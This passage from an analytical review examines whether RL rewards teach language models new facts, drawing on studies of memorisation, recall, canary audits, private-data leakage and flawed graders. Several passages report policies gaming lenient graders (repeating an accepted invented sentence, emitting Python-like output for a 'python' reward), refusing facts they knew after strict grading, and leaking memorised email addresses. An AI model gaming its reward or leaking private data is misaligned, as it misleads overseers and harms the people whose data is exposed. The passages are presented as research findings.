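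Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, give a further reason to doubt that a well-fitted reward model contains particular facts. They trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of two collections of human preferences, then compared how each pair of answers was scored by models trained with and without it. The models disproportionately memorised easy pairs, where people had strongly preferred one answer. In one collection, with answers from 21 chat models, the reward models relied heavily on traces of which chat model had written an answer. The study used preferences rather than invented facts, but a reward model trained on locker codes could take similar shortcuts if its training data contained any.

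The policy also had little chance of guessing a path, because it didn't have the list of 100 paths. It would have had to invent a string like "/Users/michael/Desktop/Hidden/MichaelDavis" and put it in the right program. With the list, it would have faced the same odds as with a locker code. An RL run with no matching samples would give the same 0%, whatever data the reward model held.

The comparison with fine-tuning was uneven too. RL used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, while direct fine-tuning used 5 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻², more than a thousand times higher. Those fine-tuning settings look unusually aggressive. The model trained with them solved 51% of a set of single-line completion tasks, compared with 71% for the control model, which was fine-tuned much more gently on public code. The gap between 17.6% and 0.9% therefore reflects the settings as well as the method. In another part of the study,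 raising the RL learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the share of RL prompts that the policy memorised, though the share stayed small.

### Training directly on preferences

Pappu and colleagues also tested Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which doesn't use a reward model. It trains the policy directly on examples labelled good and bad, making the good ones more likely relative to the bad. After IPO, Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters reproduced 18.2% and 19.5% of the randomly chosen lines, respectively. This was about as many as the directly fine-tuned model reproduced, and about 20 times as many as after RL.

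The comparison is imperfect because the base models differ, but the difference is in the expected direction. In IPO, the policy trains on the private lines themselves, so they are no longer known only to the verifier and the policy doesn't have to guess them. Both approaches are usually called learning from preferences, which obscures this difference.

The file paths didn't follow the same pattern. After IPO, both Gemma models reproduced only 0.6% of them. The paths were evidently hard to teach by IPO even when the policy trained on their text, so the 0% after RL is weak evidence about whether a reward can convey facts. The randomly chosen lines are better evidence of a difference between the methods, because both IPO and direct fine-tuning taught a substantial share of them.

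Pappu and colleagues also studied the risk that data the policy memorised before RL will remain memorised afterwards. This risk concerns knowledge already in the weights, so studying it requires a different experiment.

### Rewarded habits and random strings

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a way to audit a company's promise not to train on documents that its customers upload. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and asks questions about them, with an instruction to include a certain string in the answer if the marker appears. The string might be a row of emoji, odd punctuation or a made-up signature such as ZXYPRKLMQST. The auditor then gives slightly better feedback to answers that contain the string. If the company trains on the documents, the reward model should learn to score answers with the string higher when the marker is present, and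 the policy should become somewhat more likely to produce the string in those cases.

The researchers simulated this with Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using GRPO and PPO. The planted examples made up 1% of the data. They trained 50 policies with the documents and 50 without on each of two tasks, answering questions about documents and summarising meetings. They measured how much the marker raised the log-probability of the string in documents that neither the reward model nor the policy had trained on.

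| Task | Reward model's preference for the string when the marker is present | Rise in the policy's log-probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 0.48 | 0.08 | 17% |
| Meeting summaries | 0.53 | 0.12 | 23% |

The policy's shift is small. A rise of 0.08 in natural-log units makes the string about 8% more likely, and a rise of 0.12 makes it about 13% more likely. By averaging over many documents, Chen and colleagues still identified 67% of the question-answering policies trained on documents, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The shift almost disappeared when only 0.1% of the examples were planted.

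Chen and colleagues describe RL as a lossy channel that passes on 17–23% of the reward model's signal. They calculate this percentage by dividing a change in log-probability by a difference in reward. The two have no common unit, and multiplying all the rewards by ten would change the ratio without necessarily changing the policy, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of the reward model's knowledge reached the policy. The figures do show that a strong preference in the reward model had only a weak effect on the policy after one pass through the data.

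They also suggest that the KL penalty caused much of the loss, but its weight in their GRPO runs, 0.04, seems too low for that. By the formula for the penalised optimum, a reward difference of 0.48 could raise the log-probability by about 0.48/0.04 = 12, which is 150 times the shift they found. The calculation is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but it suggests that the policies stopped far short of the optimum. A single pass with few planted examples is a more plausible cause.

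The string also isn't a verifier-only fact, because the instruction in the policy's prompt stated it. Chen and colleagues report that their auditing method needed a strong instruction, because without one the policy wouldn't produce the string often enough for GRPO to reinforce it through the higher rewards it earned. They also report that very rare symbols were infeasible for the same reason. The instruction was absent at test time, so the remaining association between marker and string did come from the weights.

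For comparison, Chen and colleagues put a random ten-token string in the documents and gave no reward for writing it. After RL, they tested whether policies trained on the documents gave the string a higher probability than other policies did. The AUROC was 0.54. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen policy trained on the documents scores higher than a randomly chosen policy that wasn't, so 0.5 is guessing. For the rewarded habit, the AUROC was 0.76. Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that RL doesn't make a policy memorise text from the documents.

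The experiment can't show that rewards fail to teach random strings, because no reward depended on this one. It also doesn't show a difference between RL and SFT, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that even with SFT, a model barely memorizes a code that is visible in the prompt. When GPT-OSS-20B could read each code in the prompt and had to repeat it in its answer, the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When they hid the prompt's copy of the code but kept the one in the target answer, exposure reached its maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The model apparently memorizes a code only when it can't learn to copy it from the prompt instead.

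The policy could see Chen and colleagues' random string in the same way, so a similar test after SFT might also have given results near chance. The finding is a strong argument for keeping the locker code out of the prompt, because a policy trained with 49 in the prompt can earn every reward and still not know the code once it is removed.

### How closely the designs match the test

| | Tan and colleagues | Pappu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
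|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.5 billion parameters, LoRA | 1.8 billion parameters | 1.5 and 2 billion parameters |
| Verifier | Answer key | Trained reward model | Trained reward model |
| Target kept from the policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target drawn at random | Yes | Paths only, from a list of 100 | Yes, for the random string |
| Amount of RL | 3 passes, 8 answers per visit | About 11 passes, 177 in one run | 1 pass, 8 answers per visit with GRPO |
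| RL learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ (GRPO), 5 × 10⁻⁶ (PPO) |
| SFT learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | No SFT comparison |
| KL penalty weight | 0.04 | 0.005 in the weak-penalty runs | 0.04 (GRPO), 0.01 (PPO) |
| Chance to reward the target | 0 to 10 matches per code planted 64 times | Very low for the file paths | High, because the prompt names the rewarded string |

Tan and colleagues come closest to the complete design. Their codes were random and absent from everything the GRPO policy read, the answer key contained them, and the researchers counted the matching samples. The result fits the case where SFT works, RL stays near chance, and few samples match, so more sampling might change it. The model is also the smallest of the three, and there is no evidence on whether a larger one would guess more evenly or store more from each match.

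Pappu and colleagues used a trained reward model, which Tan and colleagues did not, but they did not show that it held the facts. Chen and colleagues measured both a preference in the reward model and the corresponding change in the policy, which would be a good idea for any future test. However, their policy could read the string it was supposed to learn.

No published study appears to have compared RL, RFT and SFT on the same set of invented facts with a trained reward model. Some studies make part of this comparison. For example, *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) compares RL and SFT on synthetic mathematics problems and real-world questions, but it tests reasoning rather than recall of invented facts.

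Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO and RFT uses the right methods and an exact checker, but its counting problems test a skill rather than knowledge of facts. GRPO solved 77.8% of new problems and RFT 66.9%, about the same as the untrained model's 67.3%, although Chaudhry had tried nine combinations of settings for RFT and only one for GRPO. Repeating RFT in three rounds narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. These results are not grounds for expecting the same ranking with locker codes, because the scores depend on what carries over from practised problems to new ones, and nothing carries over from one person's code to another's.

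RFT is the arm I would most want to see added to Tan and colleagues' experiment, and it would be cheap.

With 1,536 guesses at a probability of 0.18% each, the untrained model has about a 94% chance of producing a given code at least once. Comparing the guesses with the answer key would identify the correct one, and SFT could then train on it as often as necessary. In the original experiment, 12 exposures were enough for SFT to store 5.4 of a code's 6.6 bits. RFT would therefore probably store most of the codes planted 64 times, while GRPO stored none with the same verifier and the same number of guesses. The matching rule would first need to be stricter, since RFT would otherwise also train on answers like "490".

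A fairer trial of GRPO needs more guesses that match the answer key. If the policy first learned to answer with evenly spread two-digit numbers, about 8,000 guesses per code would produce around 80 matches. Nine in ten runs succeeded with that many matches in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles. Testing 18 codes would take 144,000 very short answers. Some of these runs should use SFT's learning rate, and half should use a second answer key.

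The reward-model arm would take more work. The experimenter would train a reward model on each person's code, with the other 99 codes as wrong answers, and start RL only after confirming that the model scored the right code highest for every person. Training the same policy with the answer key as the grader would then show whether any failure came from the reward model or from learning by reward.

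## Better recall of facts the model already had

RL did not teach any of the random codes that Tan and colleagues planted, but it can raise a model's score on real trivia questions by ten percentage points or more. Both results can hold if the model already knew many of the trivia answers and RL made it better at recalling them.

A *latent fact* is one that the policy learned in earlier training but rarely states when asked. Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have* gives an example. Asked whose early stories make up "Plain Tales from the Hills", GPT-OSS-20B considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid". After RL on trivia questions, it answered "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. The model had probably learned this fact before RL, rather than from the verifier's answer key, because its pretraining text almost certainly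 named Kipling as the book's author many times.

Tests on real facts therefore can't show whether rewards teach new ones. A model that answers a question correctly only after training may have had the fact in its weights all along.

### Stored but not recalled

Latent facts seem to be common, even in strong models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question. To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer four questions correctly without the passage, two of which tested the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without written reasoning. Some of these facts are only partly latent,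 since a model that missed just one of the four questions was counted as unable to recall the fact.

A small hint can also help a model recall an answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. Where the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

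But the right first token can also help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored. If a model wrote numbers one digit at a time, telling it that Ilse Marrant's code starts with 4 would raise its chance of guessing 49 from 1% to 10%, even if it had stored nothing about her. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right first tokens with wrong ones that began the same type of answer and that the model had given about the same probability. The models continued the right ones more confidently, which is better evidence that they had stored the answers.

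### RL on trivia without written reasoning

Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough study of RL on real facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B with GRPO on four sets of trivia questions. The models had to answer with a name or short phrase and no reasoning, so that better scores would reflect better recall. A judge with the reference answer gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. People also checked 200 answers, and the judge never accepted one that they rejected.

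The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, but kept those that only shared an answer with one. For example, "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" could stay in the test even if a training question asked who created Hermione Granger. Rewarding the model for answering "J.K. Rowling" to the training question might well help it answer the test question.

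The table gives the three models' average percentage accuracy on the test questions. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the reference answer over its most common wrong answer. SimpleQA is a question set designed to be difficult.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
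| RFT | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| RL | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

RL improved accuracy by an average of about 27% relative to the same models before RL, or about 36% when SimpleQA is excluded. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, also improved, from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

RL did far better than SFT and DPO on Natural Questions, although those methods trained on the reference answers and the RL policy received only verdicts on its answers. This is consistent with better recall, because the answer to one trivia question seldom contains the answer to another. Answers shared between training and test questions are a less likely explanation, since SFT had at least as good a chance to learn them. On PopQA, however, RL's lead over SFT was small, and for Qwen it was almost zero (22.3% against 22.1%).

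RFT came second on two of the four sets. It had up to 75 guesses per question, in 15 rounds of five, compared with 40 in the RL runs, but it still did not match RL. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy under RFT peaked and then collapsed. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to training only on correct answers.

Part of the gain in an experiment like this could come from learning the expected form of an answer. Researchers at Columbia University trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with a reward that favoured exact matches, and its exact-match score on Natural Questions rose from 6.0% to 18.2%. When a language model first extracted the answer from each response, the score rose only from 30.7% to 34.9%. Yang and colleagues used a judge that graded meaning, which should reduce this problem. SFT would also have taught the expected form, unless its side effects cancelled the benefit.

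To find out which mistakes RL corrected, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, then looked at questions on which the untrained model's most likely answer was wrong. RL corrected about 52% of these mistakes when the right answer had appeared in 9–16 of the samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in at least 65. Even when the right answer had never appeared, RL corrected 6–13% of the mistakes.

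Yang and colleagues also compared the models when allowed several attempts. After RL, the models did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the gap between the models before and after RL was much smaller, so even before RL they could produce most of the answers that it made reliable. The researchers conclude that RL mainly shifts probability towards facts the model already has.

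That conclusion is reasonable for the test questions, but the test design could hardly have led to any other, because it excluded the training facts, which are the ones the rewards could have taught. The locker test instead covers exactly the facts that earned the rewards.

### Absent from 128 samples

Yang and colleagues grouped the training questions by how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples before RL, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from three of the groups.

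| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain after training on these questions alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions with no right answers made up only about 18% of the training data but, according to the abstract, drove about 83% of the gain. The three groups' shares of the gain add up to far more than 100%, however, so they overlap. A model could have gotten much of the improvement from one group by training on another instead.

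This is compatible with the argument that a policy can't learn from answers it never samples, because an answer missing from 128 samples can still turn up later. If the model gives an answer 0.5% of the time, there is a 53% chance that 128 samples will all miss it, and an 18% chance that at least one of 40 guesses during training will hit it. The average reward on these questions started close to zero and rose steadily, which fits this explanation. Practice on other questions probably helped too, because on the test questions RL brought out some answers that it had never rewarded.

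Even a large sample can miss facts that a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7–9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or who someone married. On 56% of the questions, a model gave no right answer in 1,000 samples. They then added the right answer to the list and scored every answer with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Some of these rankings may be luck, particularly where the model had produced only a few different wrong answers.

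A model that is sampled many times can produce the right answer by luck without knowing it, as it could with a locker code. Gekhman and colleagues make the same point about real questions. The test is whether the right answer appears more often than guessing would predict. The rate expected from guessing is easy to calculate for a random code but hard to calculate for a question about who wrote a book.

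The rising reward on the hardest training questions therefore has at least two explanations. Some answers were probably facts the model had already stored. Others may have been lucky guesses that the reward then made more likely, in which case the model learned those facts from the reward. With real facts, the reward alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

On SimpleQA, no method made a meaningful difference. Before this training, the models got about 4% of the questions right, and Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to having too few correct answers to reward. The models may also not have stored most of the facts, in which case better recall couldn't help on the test. The test left out the SimpleQA facts the models trained on, so it doesn't show whether they learned any of those.

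### Rare facts in training and common facts in the test

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, suggest how RL could improve recall in general. A model may reach a fact through related ones, which they call traversal. To identify the medical procedure with code 57.95, for instance, it can recall the chapter, then the range of codes, then the procedure. When they told DeepSeek-V3 to work through a set of medical codes this way, it trailed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 7.5 points instead of 23.7. The prompt contained no medical facts, so the model must have had useful knowledge that it wasn't applying. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and partial knowledge can be enough to rule out wrong options.

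They also ran a controlled experiment, which they describe as knowledge injection. For 5,000 PopQA questions, they counted how often the subject and the answer appeared near each other in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. They trained on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and tested on 208 whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. Qwen3-8B had answered all of them wrongly in three attempts. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, and the test questions asked about other things, such as composers and parents.

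| Training | Right answers to the 208 test questions |
|---|---|
| SFT | 2 |
| RFT, answers sampled once | 5 |
| RFT, new answers for every batch | 20 |
| GRPO, answers sampled once | 7 |
| GRPO, new answers on every pass | 16 |
| GRPO, new answers before every update | 21 |

RL raised accuracy from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT reached about 1%. The training facts were unrelated to the test facts, so the gain can't have come from reading the test answers or being rewarded for them. This is good evidence that practice at recalling some facts can help a model recall others.

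The experiment doesn't test whether rewards inject knowledge, although it is described that way, because its score covers only the common facts and not the 731 rare ones that the verifier graded. The rare facts are also real, and Dolma is only a stand-in for Qwen's pretraining text, so Qwen's training may have included some of them.

The starting score of 0% also needs some caution, because the researchers selected questions the model had got wrong. A model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time. Also, 44 of the test questions asked for a capital, country, occupation, religion or sport, which are fairly easy to guess. The model got only 21 answers right in total, so a few lucky guesses would matter. But luck alone doesn't explain why SFT did so much worse on the same questions.

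Zhang and colleagues' results for RFT look different from those of Yang and colleagues, who found that it did much worse than RL. When the answers were sampled may explain much of this difference. Zhang and colleagues sampled new answers for every batch, whereas Yang and colleagues sampled them once per round and then trained on the whole set. GRPO also did worse when it used older samples. However, the test was small, and the 95% interval for GRPO's lead over the best version of RFT runs from about −4 to +5 points, so either could be moderately better.

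For locker codes, fresh samples should help less, because no improvement in recall will bring out a code that isn't there.

### Private addresses in the pretraining data

Better recall can also expose private information that the model has stored. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three models with GRPO on 1,052 factual questions that involved no email addresses. Before and after training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public. They worded the request five ways and sampled ten answers each time. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew.

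| Model | Addresses recalled out of 200, before and after RL | Real addresses listed without a name, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 |

The verifier in this experiment held no addresses, so the rewards can't have supplied them. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.8% of the requests both before and after training, so greater willingness to answer doesn't explain its increase either. About 82% of the addresses it listed were real both times, which suggests that it wasn't just inventing more of them. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each model's results from the point in training when it recalled the most addresses.

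RL could make a model reveal more private records from its pretraining data, even if the company kept all of those records out of the training questions and the grader. Testing the model for private data only before RL would miss this change. Pappu and colleagues studied a different risk by putting private code in the reward model.

### Invented facts as a control

Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked the models for the addresses of 100 invented people. None of these addresses appeared in the Enron emails, and the models never produced one. This gives a baseline for how many addresses a model can produce without having seen them in training.

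The comparison would have been stronger if the invented addresses had looked more like the real ones. The researchers removed real addresses that followed a standard pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, but some of the rest may have followed looser patterns, such as a nickname in place of the first name. The invented addresses combined a fragment of the name with a two-digit number, which is much harder to guess. A model that had become better at guessing company addresses could therefore have scored higher on the real people and still scored zero on the invented ones.

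A test of whether rewards teach facts must also include invented facts in the verifier. An experimenter could train one policy on both real trivia and invented locker codes, choosing trivia questions that the untrained policy answers correctly about as rarely as it gives the right code, say 0.5% of the time. If both improved equally, reinforcing lucky guesses would be enough to explain the gains. If only the trivia improved, the rewards must have helped the policy recall something it had already stored.

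An invented fact works as a control only if the policy can't guess it, and names can make guessing easier. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) found that language models predict nationality from a name better than specialised classifiers do, and that when they get the country wrong, they often still get the region right. A policy asked where the invented Ilse Marrant was born might well guess Germany first, and if a language model invented her biography, it may also have chosen Germany because of her name.

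By Gekhman and colleagues' rule, an answer is easy to guess if there are few possible values and the same value applies to many subjects. Capitals and occupations are easy to guess by this rule, but spouses are not. Asking a model each question beforehand, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did with GPT-4o, can miss an answer that the model would guess one time in ten.

If the policy can guess a fact such as a birthplace from a person's name, rewards could teach it to rely on what it already knows about names. Drawing each birthplace at random removes the link between name and birthplace. But if Ilse Marrant is assigned Peru, a policy that expects Germany will guess Peru less often than chance, and a failure to learn her birthplace will be harder to interpret. A locker code avoids most of this problem, since her name gives the policy little basis for preferring one number to another.

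## What a judge passes on to new questions

A verdict on Ilse Marrant's locker code doesn't help with anyone else's. But a pattern across many verdicts can affect how the policy answers questions the verifier never marked, as long as the policy can recognise the pattern in the question or in its own answer. For example, if the verifier rejected every code for a locker in the basement, the policy could start treating new questions about basement lockers differently, because it can read the word "basement".

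Yue and Vance measured both effects in 814 RL runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short trivia questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when more than half of the answers were accepted. In each run, they trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

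The graders differed widely in knowledge. One was an answer key. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than the policies, graded without seeing a reference answer, as did five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. One of these five, Qwen3.5-9B, also judged some runs with the reference answer in its prompt. Yue and Vance built other graders and deliberately put errors in them.

The questions were all about real facts, so these runs can't replace the locker test, but they show how far a verifier's knowledge and errors spread.

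### Wrong answers learned one question at a time

Yue and Vance's hash grader accepted wrong answers arbitrarily. The policy learned many of those verdicts, but only for the questions it had practised.

This resembles the locker test in that only the grader had the information about which wrong answers earned a reward. Different runs also used different hash tables, so they can serve as controls for each other, like the two answer keys in the complete design. Yue and Vance looked at wrong answers that the untrained policy had given in 2 to 7 of 32 samples, and counted how often each became the policy's final answer to its training question.

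| Wrong answer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the run's own grader | 26.0% | 20.7% |
| Rejected by the run's own grader | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Accepted by another run's grader | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Rejected by another run's grader | 9.6% | 7.1% |

The large gap appears only with the grader that gave the rewards. This is good evidence that a reward can teach an arbitrary answer that the policy sometimes samples, even a false one.

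However, the policy had a considerable head start. Each question came up about five times with eight sampled answers, for a total of about 41 guesses. In 41 guesses, an answer that starts at 2 to 7 in 32 would turn up three to nine times, while a locker code with a 1% chance would turn up 0.4 times on average. One of Tan and colleagues' codes matched ten times and its probability still barely changed, but it started at around 0.2%, and their learning rate was a fifth of Yue and Vance's. Neither experiment shows what happens to an answer that starts out rare and gets dozens of rewards.

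Training with ordinary judges also taught policies wrong answers. With four of the judges at the default threshold, the policy switched from its earlier answer to a wrong one on 7–19 of every 100 PopQA training questions. Across the judges' runs, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it more often than the other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

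Repeating questions mattered more than training for longer. The share of wrong samples that the judge accepted had risen by 12 points the second time a question came up and by 24–28 points the fifth time. A hundred extra training steps without extra repetitions added at most 3 points. This supports asking about the same people many times in the locker test.

A similar problem occurs in programming when a faulty program passes incomplete tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such errors, which affect particular tasks and persist throughout training. *Checking the Checkers* lists an experiment in which incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

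### How much a grader's knowledge adds

A grader that knows the right answers could still help on new questions by teaching the policy which of its own answers to trust. To test this, Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a rule applied to the untrained one. The untrained policy answers each new question 32 times, and the rule picks the most common answer. On the questions where the fewest samples agree, the rule gives "I don't know" instead, for as many questions as the trained policy refused. For both, a right answer scores 100, "I don't know" 50 and a wrong answer 0.

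| Grader | Wrong answers corrected, per 100 questions | Right answers made wrong, per 100 questions | Score compared with the 32-sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Judge shown the reference | 1.9 | 1.1 | +1.0 |
| The policy's own vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.4 |

The trained policies were about as good at choosing what to answer as the untrained policy was when it voted over 32 answers. Training is still useful, because generating one answer takes much less compute than generating 32. But the similar performance means the policies mostly learned to act on their own uncertainty.

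The last row gives the effect of training with a grader that adds no outside knowledge. Compared with that grader, the answer key produced 0.4 more corrected answers per 100 questions, after subtracting answers made wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 0.8 more, and the judge shown the reference produced 1.2 more. A grader's knowledge therefore corrected about one answer in a hundred. That estimate may be too high, because some test questions closely resembled training questions. Without those questions, the three figures fall to about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8.

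The policies could have scored higher. After training with the answer key, Qwen scored 71.4 on PopQA, but it would have scored 79.2 if it had kept every right answer and refused the rest.

These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' recall gains of ten points or more, but the training was very different. Yang and colleagues used up to 10,000 training questions, a KL weight of 0.001 and no reward for refusing, compared with 750 questions, a weight of 0.2 and a reward of 0.5 in Yue and Vance's runs. The stronger KL penalty kept Yue and Vance's policies close to their starting point. With the penalty, 8–17% of the policies' answers to new questions changed, compared with 22–94% without it.

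Those changes weren't always improvements. In two runs without the penalty, a lenient judge reduced Llama's accuracy on new questions from 74.9% to 38.6%, while the corresponding Qwen runs gained 1.4 points. The figure of one answer in a hundred is therefore specific to this training method and isn't a general limit. The larger gains in Yang and colleagues' study also don't show that a grader's knowledge spreads to new questions, since the policy could have been recalling facts it already had.

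### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

At their default thresholds, most of the judges accepted too many answers for the policy to learn when to refuse, so Yue and Vance raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted an answer at this setting only if it gave the answer a probability above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

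Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 were about the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve of these correctly, but the strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers. Yue and Vance then tested the policy on capitals that weren't in the training questions. It refused 98% of the 187 questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before training, but only 1% of the 65 questions about capitals of present-day countries.

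To find out whether the twelve answers were responsible, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only those twelve verdicts by hand. They used a more lenient threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the new former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers (0–13% in three runs) and 90% when it rejected all twelve (79–100% in three runs). At the strict threshold, Llama refused 85% when the grader rejected only four of the twelve.

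Twelve yes/no verdicts carry at most 12 bits of information, less than two locker codes do, but they changed Llama's responses to about 160 questions it had never practised.

GRPO makes such a change easy once the policy has sampled a refusal. Suppose the policy is asked for the capital of Yugoslavia and answers "Belgrade" seven times and "I don't know" once. The refusal gets an advantage of about −2.65 if the grader accepts Belgrade, and about +2.65 if the grader rejects it, because the refusal's reward of 0.5 is then the best in the group. A policy that answered "Belgrade" all eight times would learn nothing from the rejection. But "I don't know" is the same answer for every question, so training on other questions probably makes the policy more likely to give it for this one too.

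The judges had accepted 13–45% of right answers about former states and 54–92% of those about present-day states. The policy exaggerated this difference into something close to a rule. At the strict threshold, Llama refused 62–95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

Strictness explains part of the loss. When Yue and Vance rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall rate of refusals, Llama refused 50% of the questions about former capitals and Qwen refused 19%. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. With a majority vote of five strict judges, Llama refused 95% of these questions and Qwen refused 85%.

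Llama showed a similar loss on questions asking which country a place is in. It refused 83% of those it had previously answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. Both cases involve short answers from the same trivia collection. Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of those responses didn't concentrate on particular categories, so whether the effect occurs there remains an open question.

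Wrongful rejections don't always do lasting damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones, which depend on the question or the answer. When the grader rejected correct arithmetic answers written in a certain format, training slowed down but eventually reached a similar level. The policy could switch to another format and still earn the reward. But a policy asked for the capital of Yugoslavia can't change the question, and if the grader rejects Belgrade, "I don't know" earns more reward than any other honest answer.

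### The form of an answer

A policy can also use the same form of answer for any new question. Yue and Vance compared how strongly different grading errors affected answers to new questions and to training questions.

| Grader's error | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect on training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers by hash | 1% |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of each question type | 4% |
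| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers on certain question types | 77–87% |

The errors at the top of the table depend on the individual question or answer, while those at the bottom depend on features the policy can recognise in new cases. In Chen and colleagues' canary study, the model also habitually produced the rewarded strings on new documents.

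Changing the form of a model's answers can improve their accuracy. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered Natural Questions in full sentences, about twice as long as before, and corrected about a third of its previously wrong answers. After training with the answer key, it corrected 12%. Yue and Vance read fourteen of the corrected answers and found that most plainly fixed a year or a place, though a few were graded generously. The longer form seems to have helped Llama recall facts, so we can't attribute the improvement to facts the judge knew.

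Other forms of answer do harm. A small Granite model, trained without the KL penalty, answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. When Egashira and colleagues' grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy began to write Python-like code with arbitrary numbers as the output, and its accuracy on arithmetic fell almost to zero. The single-number rule for locker codes allows few such habits.

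### A policy that grades itself

If most of the benefit on new questions comes from the policy's own uncertainty, a grader with no knowledge should provide it too. Yue and Vance tested this by sampling 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, their shared answer became the answer key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

| Grader | Qwen's score on PopQA | Llama's score on PopQA | Known former capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) |
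|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0%, 2% |
| Judge shown the reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0%, 0% |
| The policy's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9%, 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, strict threshold | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82%, 98% |

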